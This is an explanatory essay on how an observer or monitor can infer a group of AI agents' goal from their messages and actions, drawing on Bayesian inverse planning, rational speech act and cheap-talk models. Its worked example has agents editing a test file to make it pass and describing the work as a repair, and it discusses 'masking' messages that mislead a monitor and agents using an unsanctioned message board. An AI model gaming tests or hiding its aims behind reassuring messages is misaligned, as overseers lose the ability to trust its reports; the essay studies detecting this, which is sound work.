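# Messages between AI agents as evidence of a group's goal

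## The observer's problem

AI agents are programs, most of them built on language models, that work at a task over many steps by opening files, running commands and writing messages to one another. Developers often run several together. An *observer* outside the group, such as an engineer who reads its logs or another program that monitors it, may need to know what the group is trying to achieve. The observer has two kinds of evidence, what the agents tell one another and everything else they do, and must decide how much weight to give the messages relative to the actions. Cognitive scientists, economists and philosophers studied much the same question earlier for groups of people, and most of the theory comes from them.

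The observer infers the *group goal*, the outcome that best explains the members' combined behaviour. It can be an outcome that no individual member wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example in the style of the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three colleagues will take the train from an airport only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails on a different count, so each alone would refuse it. But on every count, two of the three think the train passes, so if the group binds itself to a majority vote on each count, it takes the train. An observer who had asked each colleague only for their overall conclusion would have wrongly predicted that the group would refuse.

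### Shared, coincident and conflicting goals

When the work of several agents adds up to one result, the agents may share a single goal, or they may have separate goals that happen to coincide. Their goals may also conflict, and what looks like teamwork may be a stage in a contest.

A shared goal and a coincidence can produce the same movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from John Searle in which picnickers scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the people are dancers and the run is part of their piece. Searle locates the difference in what the participants intend. Each dancer runs as part of something they are doing together, while each picnicker wants to stay dry. An observer cannot see intentions, but can look for moments when the two groups would behave differently. If one dancer falls, for example, the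 others have a reason to change what they do next, whereas picnickers would have no such reason apart from kindness.

Members can share a goal without sharing their reasons for it. Legislators from rival parties may pass a law together even though each side finds the other's motives unacceptable. An observer therefore has to specify whether the question is about passing the law, on which they agree, or about its purpose, on which they conflict. Coinciding goals can also cause harm, as when many polluters, each pursuing a private project, wreck an environment that none of them meant to damage.

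Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled how people infer from actions alone whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. With three or more agents, some may cooperate in order to compete with the rest. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, studied this in a grid world where three hunters chase prey. A hare is worth one point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth twenty points, split among the hunters who catch it, but at least two must enter its square at the same moment. In one scene, two hunters seem to be closing in on a stag together until, at the last minute, one turns off and takes a hare.

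In Shum and colleagues' model, each hypothesis about which hunters are on the same team implies a different way of planning. Hunters on one team plan as if a single controller moved them all to maximise their summed reward. A hunter alone predicts what the others will do and picks the best response. The observer then looks for the arrangement of teams that makes the hunters' moves most probable. Shum and colleagues concede that their computations scale poorly. Three agents can form teams in five ways, which is manageable, but ten can do so in 115,975 ways. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported about 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

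Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, avoid the difficulty by treating the team from the start as one mind with one goal and one plan. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it rules out coincidence and conflict as explanations before they consider any evidence.

### Working back from actions

*Inverse planning* means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed behaviour a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare it to vision in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision infers the scene from the image. Similarly, a planner works from a goal to actions, and an observer infers the goal from those actions.

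The tool for going back is Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability of each goal before the evidence, and arrives at a *posterior*, its probability once the evidence is in. For a goal *g* and evidence *e*:

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

When there are only two candidate goals, an observer can get the same answer more quickly by multiplying the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one goal than under the other. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks.

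The rule needs a value for *P(e | g)*, the probability of the behaviour given the goal, and here the planning model comes in. Perfect planners would never take a detour, and real agents do, so the usual assumption is that agents are *noisily rational*. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value for the goal:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

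*Q* is the value of action *a* in situation *s* for an agent with goal *g*. In a maze, for instance, it is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that action. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect planner. An action whose *Q* is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable when β is 1, and about 148 times as probable when β is 5.

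How strongly an action points to a goal depends on what else the agent could have done. Baker and colleagues showed people animations of an agent walking round a wall, with possible goals in the two far corners. When the wall was solid, the walk fitted both goals, and people rated them about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, people judged one of the goals less likely from early in the same walk.

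The discussion from here on uses an example with invented numbers. Two agents share a code repository in which a faulty program causes an automated test to fail. The observer considers two possible group goals: repairing the fault (R), with a prior of 0.7, and only making the tests pass (T), with a prior of 0.3. One agent then edits the test file. Agents repairing a fault seldom need to do this, though occasionally the test itself is wrong, so the observer puts the probability of the edit at 0.1 under R. Editing the test is one of the easiest ways to achieve T, so the observer puts the probability at 0.6 under T.

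$$P(R \mid \text{edit}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.07}{0.25} = 0.28$$

One edit has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of T, which is enough to change repair from the likely explanation to the unlikely one. An observer who trusted the agents more at the start, say with a prior of 0.9 for R, would still give R a probability of 0.6 after the same edit and might reasonably wait for more evidence.

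The calculation also assumes that the two agents share a goal, since only one of them edited the file. If their goals were unrelated, each with the same prior of 0.7 for repair, the probability that the editor's goal was repair would fall to 0.28, while the probability for the other agent would stay at 0.7.

The 0.1 is another weak point. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, object that the noisy-rational rule leaves out how hard planning is. Agents fail because they did not look far enough ahead, which is different from making random slips along a good route. In one of their illustrations, an agent that wants a blue gem spends its first key on a door that brings it closer, when it should have collected two other keys first, and it can no longer succeed. Their own model assumes that agents search a limited distance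 ahead, act, and then plan again, so the observer can still work out that the agent wanted the blue gem. In the repository, an agent that cannot find the fault and wrongly blames the test would make the same edit in good faith. An observer who expects agents of that quality should raise the 0.1. At 0.3, the posterior for R would be 0.54 instead of 0.28.

### What sets messages apart

Sending a message is also an action, and Bayes' rule applies to it in the same way, using the message's probability under each goal. But a message differs from an edit or a step through a maze in a few ways that matter to the observer.

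Because words have conventional meanings, an agent can state its goal in a message or describe a step that nobody has taken yet. When an agent edits a file, the observer must guess what the effects were for. Ying and colleagues call speech an explicit signal and goal-directed action an implicit one. In their scenarios, a human asks a robot to unlock the blue door before either of them has moved, so the observer learns something about the plan before there are any actions to interpret.

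A message also has an *addressee*, the party it is meant for. The observer is often only an *overhearer*, who receives it without being addressed. Two agents that have worked together for an hour may write "same as before, other file", which is clear to the addressee but nearly useless to anyone who joined late.

Then there is cost. In the noisy-rational rule the observer can learn from an action because its value differs from goal to goal: a walk round the wall wastes steps if the goal lies through the gap. A sentence costs next to nothing to write, whatever the group is after. Any difference in value has to come from what the sentence does to its reader, so the observer needs some account of the reader, and of what the sender wants the reader to do, before the sentence can count for much. Rational speech act models offer such an account for speakers who mean to inform, and the theory of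 cheap talk offers one for speakers who may not. (Some messages are not cheap. One that carries a working patch or a password does practical work, and the observer can treat it much like any other action.)

Agents' messages and their other actions can support different conclusions about their goal. The *declared goal* is the one the agents state in their messages, and the *revealed goal* is the one that best explains their non-communicative actions. If the agents in the repository write that they are repairing the fault but one of them edits the test file, their declared goal is R and, given the numbers above, their revealed goal is T.

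Neither the declared goal nor the revealed goal is the group goal by definition. The revealed goal is the output of a model, so it reflects any mistakes in the model's assumptions about priors, competence, and which goals to consider. A gap between the two goals therefore doesn't prove deceit, because clumsy agents that send honest messages can also produce one. The declared goal, meanwhile, can be vague. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, two people both intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple, so they don't really share an intention. Similarly, an agent pursuing R and an agent pursuing T could both sincerely write "Let's get the build working," and the observer would learn almost nothing about which goal to expect.

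### When "agreed" makes a goal

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives a reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that a group's goal exists before the messages that are evidence of it. In *Joint Commitment* (2015), she argues that people create a *joint commitment* when they openly express matching readiness to commit themselves together to something, and it is common knowledge among them that they have done so. If Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and Lily agrees, then on Gilbert's account that exchange is enough to commit them, as one body, to dancing together. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other keep to it and to rebuke the other for failing to.

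If this is right, saying "agreed" can help to create a group goal as well as report one. Before the exchange, the two agents may have had only private aims. The use of Bayes' rule above assumed that the goal was fixed. An observer who accepts Gilbert's account should instead treat an edit made before the agreement as evidence of what that agent was doing alone, and an edit made after it as evidence of the joint goal. Baker and colleagues tested a version of inverse planning in which the goal may change after any step, so that recent actions count more than old ones. An observer could use this version and treat an agreement as a moment when a change is especially likely.

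Seumas Miller, in a review of Gilbert's 2014 book *Joint Commitment*, doubts that expressions of readiness can create a joint commitment. If someone tells a friend that he is ready to commit himself, it does not follow that he has done so, and Miller sees no clear reason why two such announcements should achieve what one does not. Gilbert can reply that Bob and Lily both understand their words as completing the commitment, which is hard to deny in the dancing case. It is less obvious that a language model understands "agreed" this way when it routinely writes the word at the start of every task.

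The dispute matters less to an observer who wants to predict behaviour than to one who wants to assign blame. Gilbert's commitments concern what the parties owe one another. In an example that Miller takes from Gilbert's book, Ned and Olive agree to walk to the top of a hill, but on the way each privately realises that they will not get there and keeps quiet about it. Gilbert holds that they still share the intention to reach the top because they agreed to. Miller replies that neither of them has that goal any more. To predict where they will stop, an observer would do better to watch their pace than to rely on their agreement. An agreement between agents built on language models can also affect their actions in a simpler way, which needs no theory of commitment to explain. The word "agreed" stays in the text that each agent reads before its next step, and it can change what the agent does.

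## Theory when agents speak to help each other

Senders who want their partner to understand them are the easiest to model, because the observer can ask which message would have best served that purpose.

### How a listener interprets a helpful speaker

The cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the basic *rational speech act* (RSA) model in 2012. In the model, speakers choose words to inform a listener, and listeners infer what the speaker meant from that choice. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds up the model in three layers.

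In the earlier example of two agents in a repository, the first agent has studied the failing test and has a plan. The plan may need the second agent to change nothing, to change the program, or to change both the program and the test. The first agent can choose from three messages: "please change the program", "please change the program and the test", and silence. At first, the second agent thinks the three plans are equally likely.

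The bottom layer is a *literal listener*, who takes words at face value. On receiving a message *u*, this listener rules out every state of affairs *s* in which *u* is false and otherwise keeps the prior:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s)$$

The double brackets equal 1 if *u* is true of *s* and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. "Please change the program" is true of two plans, since a plan to change both files includes changing the program, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. The longer request fits only one plan, which gets a probability of 1. Silence fits all three, so each gets a third.

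Above the literal listener sits a *speaker*, who picks messages by their effect on that listener:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

This is the noisy-rational rule from inverse planning, with messages in place of actions and α in place of β. *C* is the cost of a message. Suppose α is 1 and *C* is 0 for every message. A speaker whose plan needs only the program changed then asks for that with probability 0.6 and stays silent with probability 0.4. If the plan needs both changes, the speaker makes the longer request with probability 0.55, makes the shorter one with probability 0.27 and stays silent with probability 0.18. If the plan needs neither change, silence is the only true option.

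The top layer is a *pragmatic listener*, who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's habits and not to the bare meaning of the words:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The table gives the probability of each plan, first for the literal listener and then for the pragmatic one.

| Message | Nothing needed | Change program | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.33 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
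| "Please change the program" | 0 → 0 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.31 |
| "Please change the program and the test" | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The short request now favours changing only the program by more than two to one, because a speaker who also wanted the test changed would probably have used the better sentence available. Scontras and colleagues get the same effect with coloured shapes. A listener who hears "blue" when the choice includes a blue square and a blue circle leans towards the square, because "circle" would have identified the circle with certainty.

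Silence also becomes informative. The literal listener learns nothing from it, but the pragmatic listener infers that most likely no help is needed. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the speaker talks when there is something to say. If α is 4, the probability that nothing is needed rises from 0.63 to 0.85. If writing a message takes enough effort to halve its weight in the speaker's choice, the probability drops to 0.53. An observer should therefore read less into a terse agent's silence than into a talkative one's.

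An observer can use the speaker layer as an *utterance model*, an estimate of how probable each message is given a goal and a plan. But the addressee may know things that an overhearer doesn't. Suppose both agents know that tests in this repository are usually out of date, so they start with odds of seven to three for "change both" over "change the program". After the short request, the second agent would still slightly favor "change both", with a probability of 0.51. An observer who started with a flat prior would favor "change the program" after reading the same request.

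There is a more serious difficulty in using RSA for evidence about goals. With a flat prior, the speaker's rule separates into three factors:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \underbrace{[\![u]\!](s)}_{\text{truth}} \times \underbrace{\left(\tfrac{1}{n(u)}\right)^{\alpha}}_{\text{informativeness}} \times \underbrace{e^{-\alpha C(u)}}_{\text{economy}}$$

Here *n(u)* is the number of states that *u* is true of. Scontras and colleagues match the factors to three maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, informative and brief. A careless speaker, with a low α, will often be vague or long-winded. But the truth factor is zero for a false message at any value of α, so even this speaker never says anything false. An observer who used the rule unchanged would treat a single message as proof of its content, and no later action could change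 that conclusion. Even honest agents make mistakes, so an observer has to assign false messages some probability.

### From a message to a team's goal

The listener in the example was trying to work out a plan, but an observer wants to know the goal behind it. Ying and colleagues infer that goal by combining an utterance model with inverse planning. In their maze, a human and a robot work together so that the human can pick up one of four coloured gems. Each door opens only with a key of the same colour, and the human may give the robot an instruction at the start.

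The calculation begins with a prior of one quarter for each gem. For each gem, a planning program works out how the pair should move, taking turns, and the noisy-rational rule turns the route lengths into a probability for every move. This gives the observer a joint plan for each goal.

The program then predicts what the human would say under each plan. It follows the plan to the end without any noise and deletes the steps that are not worth mentioning, such as walking, while keeping steps such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. The human speaks with probability 0.95 if anything is left for the robot to do, and 0.05 otherwise.

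Finally, the observer needs the probability of the exact words. Ying and colleagues get it from Curie, a version of the language model GPT-3. They show Curie seven examples, each a list of steps followed by a request for them, and then the list of steps from the plan in question. They then read off the probability Curie gives to the instruction the human uttered. Because Curie only scores an existing sentence, nobody has to list the possible messages in advance.

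For an instruction *u* and moves *a* by the two agents, the posterior multiplies everything together:

$$P(g \mid u, a) \propto P(g)\;P(u \mid \pi_g)\,\prod_{t} P(a_{1,t} \mid \pi_g)\,P(a_{2,t} \mid \pi_g)$$

The symbol *π* with subscript *g* is the joint plan for goal *g*. In one scene, the human can walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems are behind a red door and a blue door. The human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" This is evidence against the green gem, which the human can reach without help, and against the red gem, which is nearer the red door. The yellow and blue gems are now the likelier goals, and an observer has to use the pair's later moves to tell which one it is.

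If the human had said nothing, green would have been the most likely goal under the same model. Silence has probability 0.95 if the goal is green and 0.05 if it is any of the other three gems, so the probability of green rises from 0.25 to 0.86 before anyone moves.

That result depends on an assumption that the same group later changed. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues let the human speak at any step and mention only some of the planned actions, so an instruction that leaves out a necessary key is less surprising. But in this version the chance of speaking is the same whatever the plan, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the observer learns nothing from it. Which version suits a group of software agents depends on when they write. Silence is worth noticing if their instructions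 require a status line after every step, but probably not if they write at no set times.

The 2023 model's inferences came close to people's in small mazes, but Ying and colleagues acknowledge two limits of its utterance model. They chose by hand which actions count as worth mentioning, and the human in the model can describe only the most efficient plan, whereas real speakers forget steps and describe worse plans. Choosing by hand is easy when the candidates are keys and doors. In a code repository, an agent might mention a file, a failing line, a suspicion about the cause or a preference for small changes, and an observer who left any of these out would misjudge how surprising the message was.

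### Why would a single mind talk?

Ying and colleagues treat the human and robot as one mind because modeling them separately quickly becomes complicated. The robot may not know the goal at first, so a full model would have to represent the robot's guesses about it, how the human chooses words to improve those guesses, and perhaps how the robot reasons about why the human chose those words.

Modelling a team as one mind also removes its members' reason to speak. The model's inventors raise this problem themselves: "Why communicate the plan, if everybody knows what it is?" They reply that an outsider may accept a rough model because it takes little computation, and that team members may themselves think as if they shared one mind, even though they don't.

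The second defence comes from the *Imagined We* account, which *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends to messages. The starting point is an ideal team that would not need messages, because a central mind controls the members as if they were its limbs. In reality, each member can only imagine the central mind, by asking how someone looking down on the whole task would direct everyone, and the members may imagine it differently. Messages make their versions agree, for example when only one member knows which item the team is after.

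On this account a message is worth whatever it leads the partner to do. If *g* is the goal that the speaker has in mind, the value of a message *u* is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(u,g)] = \sum_a P(a \mid u)\,U(a,g), \qquad P(a \mid u) = \sum_{g'} P(g' \mid u)\,P(a \mid g')$$

In the second equation, the message changes which goal *g′* the partner thinks "we" have, and the partner then acts sensibly for that goal. This answers the question about messages that take no effort to send in a way that plain RSA does not. Even if writing a sentence takes no effort, sending a partner to the wrong place wastes steps for both agents.

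It also lets each agent use the division of labour to interpret words. If two items fit a request and one is much easier for the speaker to fetch, the speaker probably means the other. People seem to rely on this. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (Yun, Stacy and Gao, 2025) analysed the choices of 21 students in a grid game. Each student knew which item was the target and could walk to it or send a helper one word for its colour or shape. In the simpler trials, a second item shared a feature with the target, and a barrier sometimes made that item hard for the helper to reach. The students then chose the word for the shared feature 91.4% of the time, against 77.1% when the barrier stood elsewhere. They evidently expected the helper to disregard the item behind the barrier.

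A simulated RSA speaker did the reverse, using the shared word in 17.5% of trials when the barrier was elsewhere and in none when it was near the helper. This was because it expected the helper to walk to either item with equal probability, however far away. An observer who used that speaker as an utterance model would have rated the students' favourite message as close to impossible. The comparison puts RSA at a disadvantage, however, because the simulated helper used only the literal meaning of the word. In a more difficult set of trials, the barrier also made no significant difference to the students' choices.

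Stacy and colleagues ran simulations of a similar task with up to nine items. With nine, pairs that combined the Imagined We with pragmatic reasoning earned 71.5% of what a central controller would have earned. Pairs that considered only the division of labour earned 19.4%, and pairs using an RSA model that could also act earned 3.7%. The agents were built to fit the theory, so these results show that the method can work, but not that any real team uses it. Under both the Imagined We and RSA, the worst pairs had a speaker who reasoned deeply about the listener and a listener who reasoned little. An overhearer who assumes that agents reason more deeply than they do could make a similar mistake.

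The Imagined We also works without messages. In *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (2020), simulated hunters begin with random ideas about their joint target and converge on one, as each keeps inferring from the others' movements what "we" must be after. A group that sends no messages may therefore have a firm shared goal. It may have had none when it started moving, so its earliest actions are poor evidence of the goal it ended up with. An observer can still look for signs of commitment in the members' actions. *Inferring Joint Commitment from Observed Coordination* proposes a model in which one such sign is interdependence, meaning that both parties have to take part to avoid a worse outcome.

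An older theory specifies more precisely when team members must talk. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined joint intention by what members owe each other, and *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes how this works for artificial agents. If one member privately concludes that the goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters, the joint goal lapses, but that member is still committed to making sure the others know. Ned and Olive, who each gave up on the hilltop and kept quiet, would have broken this commitment. If agents carry on without saying anything after one of them has seen the test pass, an observer who accepts the theory has some reason to doubt that passing the test was their joint goal. That reason is weaker if the agents may have used channels the observer can't see.

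### Keeping the members' minds apart

Other models give each member its own goals or beliefs, which takes more work. Shum and colleagues compute a separate posterior for each hunter's stance towards the others, so their model can represent a hunter who plans to betray the rest. In *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), agents in tasks inspired by cooking use inverse planning to infer what the others are doing, then decide whether to share a sub-task or take a different one. They have no central planner, and each may be wrong about what another is doing.

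*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) raises a philosophical objection to requiring a single state of mind. It argues that agents can behave jointly without common belief, in which everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. If that is right, an observer can't conclude that two agents aren't working together just because they disagree about what the other knows.

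Modeling agents as separate minds matters most when the same words and actions fit different relationships. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions about pairs of simulated people in a household, includes one such case. John asks Mary where the beer is. She tells him to try the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have known where it was and wanted to help, or she may have thought it was somewhere else and wanted to mislead him. A model that treats the pair as one mind with one goal can represent only the first explanation.

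To cover both, Shi and colleagues have the observer consider hypotheses that each combine three things about a person: what she believes about the room, whether she means to help, hinder or ignore the other person, and what she thinks the other person wants. This makes the set of possibilities much larger. The test questions keep it manageable by supplying two of the three, so that only the third has to be inferred. Someone reading the logs of real agents is not given that information.

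The one-mind model is a reasonable place to start for the repository, because the observer is considering only two goals and has assumed that the agents share whichever one is correct.

### Adding a message to the repository example

After the edit to the test file, the probability of repair (R) was 0.28, and the probability that the agents only wanted the tests to pass (T) was 0.72. One agent then writes to the other, "we are repairing the fault." Agents repairing a fault often say something like this, so we assume the message has a probability of 0.8 under R and 0.1 under T.

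$$P(R \mid \text{edit}, \text{message}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.28}{0.8 \times 0.28 + 0.1 \times 0.72} = \frac{0.224}{0.296} \approx 0.76$$

The message has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of repair and the edit has a ratio of 6 against it, so they nearly cancel. The observer's probability of repair rises slightly, from 0.7 to about 0.76.

We can use the same numbers to update on the message's absence. If the agents had a natural occasion to write it, the probability that they would not is 0.2 under R and 0.9 under T, so its absence would lower the probability of R from 0.28 to 0.08.

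This result depends on the 0.1 probability of the sentence under T. A strict RSA speaker never says anything false, so if the sentence is false under T, that probability would be zero and the posterior for R would be 1 despite the edit. The 0.1 allows for honest but loose wording, since an agent that only wants a passing test may think of that as repair. It would be too low for agents that try to mislead a partner, or that practise *masking* by sending the message a group with an acceptable goal would send. If the probability were 0.8, the same as under R, the sentence would not favour either goal and the probability of R would stay at 0.28.

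### When the second clue depends on the first

Multiplying the two ratios was valid only if the edit and the message were independent once the goal is known. For a group with goal T, learning that an agent has edited the test must not change the probability of the message, and the same must hold for a group with goal R. Agents that work together routinely break this condition because they read each other's messages and act on them.

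Suppose that the second agent writes "edit the test file" and the first agent does so. Let the instruction have the probabilities that the unprompted edit had before, 0.1 under R and 0.6 under T. An obedient agent that receives the instruction will make the edit with a probability of, say, 0.95 under either goal. Starting from the original prior of 0.7, the observer should calculate

$$P(R \mid \text{instruction}, \text{edit}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.95} = 0.28$$

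The 0.95 cancels, so the observer has learned only from the instruction. An observer who treated the edit as a free choice and applied 0.1 and 0.6 to it again would arrive at 0.06 and almost rule out repair. If the instruction had come from the repository's human owner instead of a member of the group, the edit would not be evidence of the group's own goal, and R would stay at 0.7.

When an agent follows instructions almost regardless of its goal, an observer learns little from its compliance but a great deal from a rare refusal. Suppose that under R the first agent has a 50% chance of objecting that the test is correct, and under T only a 5% chance. The probability of R then falls from 0.28 to 0.17 if the agent complies, or rises to 0.80 if it objects.

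The same problem arises in the mazes. When the robot unlocks the blue door because the human asked it to, the formula of Ying and colleagues multiplies in the probability of the robot's moves as if the robot had known the goal all along. If the human said "blue" but meant "red", the robot's obedience would make the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deal with part of this in their 2024 model, from the robot's side. If the robot counted its own behaviour as evidence, it might conclude from having stood still so far that the human must want a gem they can get without help. They therefore have the robot update only on the human's actions and words. They say that an external observer should count both agents' actions. Counting both is sound if the robot is carrying out a plan it shares with the human, but doubtful if the robot is guessing the plan from what the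 human said.

Stacy and colleagues explicitly state the underlying assumption that actions are independent of signals *given the mind*, since in their account a signal can affect actions only by changing what the partner thinks. This is weaker than assuming independence given the team's true goal. For example, the human may want the red gem while a badly chosen word leads the robot to believe that "we" want the blue one. Conditioning on the robot's mind accounts for this mistaken belief, but an observer who merges the two minds cannot distinguish it from the human's goal.

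The repair is to score each piece of evidence in the light of what came before it. For a message *m* followed by an action *a*, it is always true that

$$P(m, a \mid g) = P(m \mid g)\;P(a \mid m, g)$$

and the second factor is where obedience belongs. Shi and colleagues apply this to whole conversations. Their method asks a language model how likely each action and utterance is, given a hypothesis about the agent and everything that both agents have said and done up to that point. They acknowledge that this becomes costly for longer events, since the history to take into account keeps growing. Their scenes involve two people in a house, whereas a group of coding agents can produce thousands of messages in an afternoon.

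The rule also applies to pairs of messages. If the second agent independently writes "we are repairing the fault" too, the ratio of 8 applies again and R rises from 0.76 to 0.96. If it simply repeats the line it has just read, the repetition has probability 1 under both goals and R stays at 0.76. Most real cases will lie in between, for example when the second agent copies with some fixed probability and otherwise writes independently.

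| Chance that the second agent copies | Likelihood ratio of its message | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the ratio nearly in half. Independent messages of this kind are rare under T, so a second one that appears under T is quite likely to be a copy. If the second agent writes something else, it cannot have copied, so the ratio is 4.5 in favour of T for any chance of copying below 100%. The probability of R would then drop from 0.76 to 0.41.

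Groups of AI agents are especially prone to this problem because developers often run many instances of one language model. The instances share their training and usually much of their instructions. If the task description contains the phrase "repair the fault", every instance may repeat it without having read the others' messages. An observer who checks only whether the agents could see each other's messages will miss this common source.

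A shared habit limits how much any number of messages can prove. Suppose that half of the 0.1 probability under T comes from the possibility that this model calls all work on failing tests "repairing the fault". Then, under T, there is a 5% chance that every instance will write the sentence, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by 0.05, which is 20, however many instances write it. The probability of R was 0.28 after the edit, so these messages cannot raise it above 0.89. Three independent messages would have taken it past 0.99.

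An observer can raise the ceiling by checking how often the model uses such a phrase when its task is clearly something other than repair, or by looking for agreement from an agent built on a different model with differently worded instructions. More messages from the same instances will not help much. The same problem affects actions. If ten instances misread the same error message in the same way and each edits a test file, the edits all come from the same mistake, so they are not independent evidence of the group's goal.

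## Theory when agents may mislead each other

In rational speech act models, speakers choose their words to give a listener accurate beliefs. Agents in one group do not always have that aim. For instance, if their developers reward them separately, one agent can gain when another believes something false. The economic theory of *cheap talk* covers this case. It deals with messages that do not directly affect the sender's reward, bind nobody and cannot be verified directly, and it assumes that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them.

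*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) begins with a firm, Rayco, that could hire Sally for a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If a job below her ability would bore her and a job above it would wear her out, she does best by telling the truth, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so her claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Rayco learns nothing. Talking is free in both cases, but Rayco can learn from it only if what Sally wants Rayco to believe depends on her actual ability.

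### How much a biased sender can convey

Between these extremes, two agents may agree that a bigger problem calls for a bigger response but disagree about how big the response should be. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what messages can convey in this case.

Suppose an agent in the repository, the sender, has studied the fault and knows what share *t* of the remaining computing budget the repair needs. Another agent, the receiver, thinks every value of *t* from 0 to 1 equally likely and has to set a budget *y*. The receiver wants *y* to equal *t*. The sender earns its reward for thorough work, so it would like a little more, *t + b*, and both agents know the bias *b*. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the standard version of the model, in which each agent loses the square of its distance from the budget it wants:

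$$U_R = -(y-t)^2, \qquad U_S = -(y-t-b)^2$$

Exact reports cannot work. If the receiver believed them, the sender would report *t + b* and get its ideal budget. If the receiver subtracted an amount to compensate, the sender would add the same amount to its report.

Vaguer messages can work. Let the sender write "small" when *t* is below some cut-off *c* and "large" when it is above. The receiver's best response is the average value of *t* in each range, which is *c*/2 after "small" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "large". For this to be an *equilibrium*, in which neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, a sender exactly at the cut-off must not care which word it uses. Its ideal budget, *c + b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two budgets on offer:

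$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The receiver grants 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". A sender whose repair needs 0.2 would like 0.3. It can exaggerate only by saying "large", but 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it truthfully says "small".

A third message would need more agreement. The same condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so three ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 12*b* is less than 1, which is not the case at a bias of 0.1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges do not fit, because the cut-off between them would be 0 or below.

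| Bias | Most messages with different meanings | Cut-offs | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

An observer who reads every message can learn no more from them than the receiver can. With a bias of 0.1, the sender writes "large" whether the repair needs 0.35 of the budget or 0.95, and no later analysis of the log can recover the difference. Precise figures don't help either, because senders can spread one meaning over several messages, as Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games*, a review of the field. "It needs 0.62" and "it needs 0.81" might both mean only "more than 0.3", and an observer who trusted the decimals would think the messages were more precise than they are.

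The sender loses from this too. Its average squared error would be 0.01 if the receiver always knew *t*, but it is 0.041 with two messages. Before studying the fault, the sender would choose to commit to honest reports if it could. Once it knows *t*, however, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the receiver knows that.

Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibrium messages take this form, with one message per range, in far more cases than the example with squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

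### Why babbling is always possible

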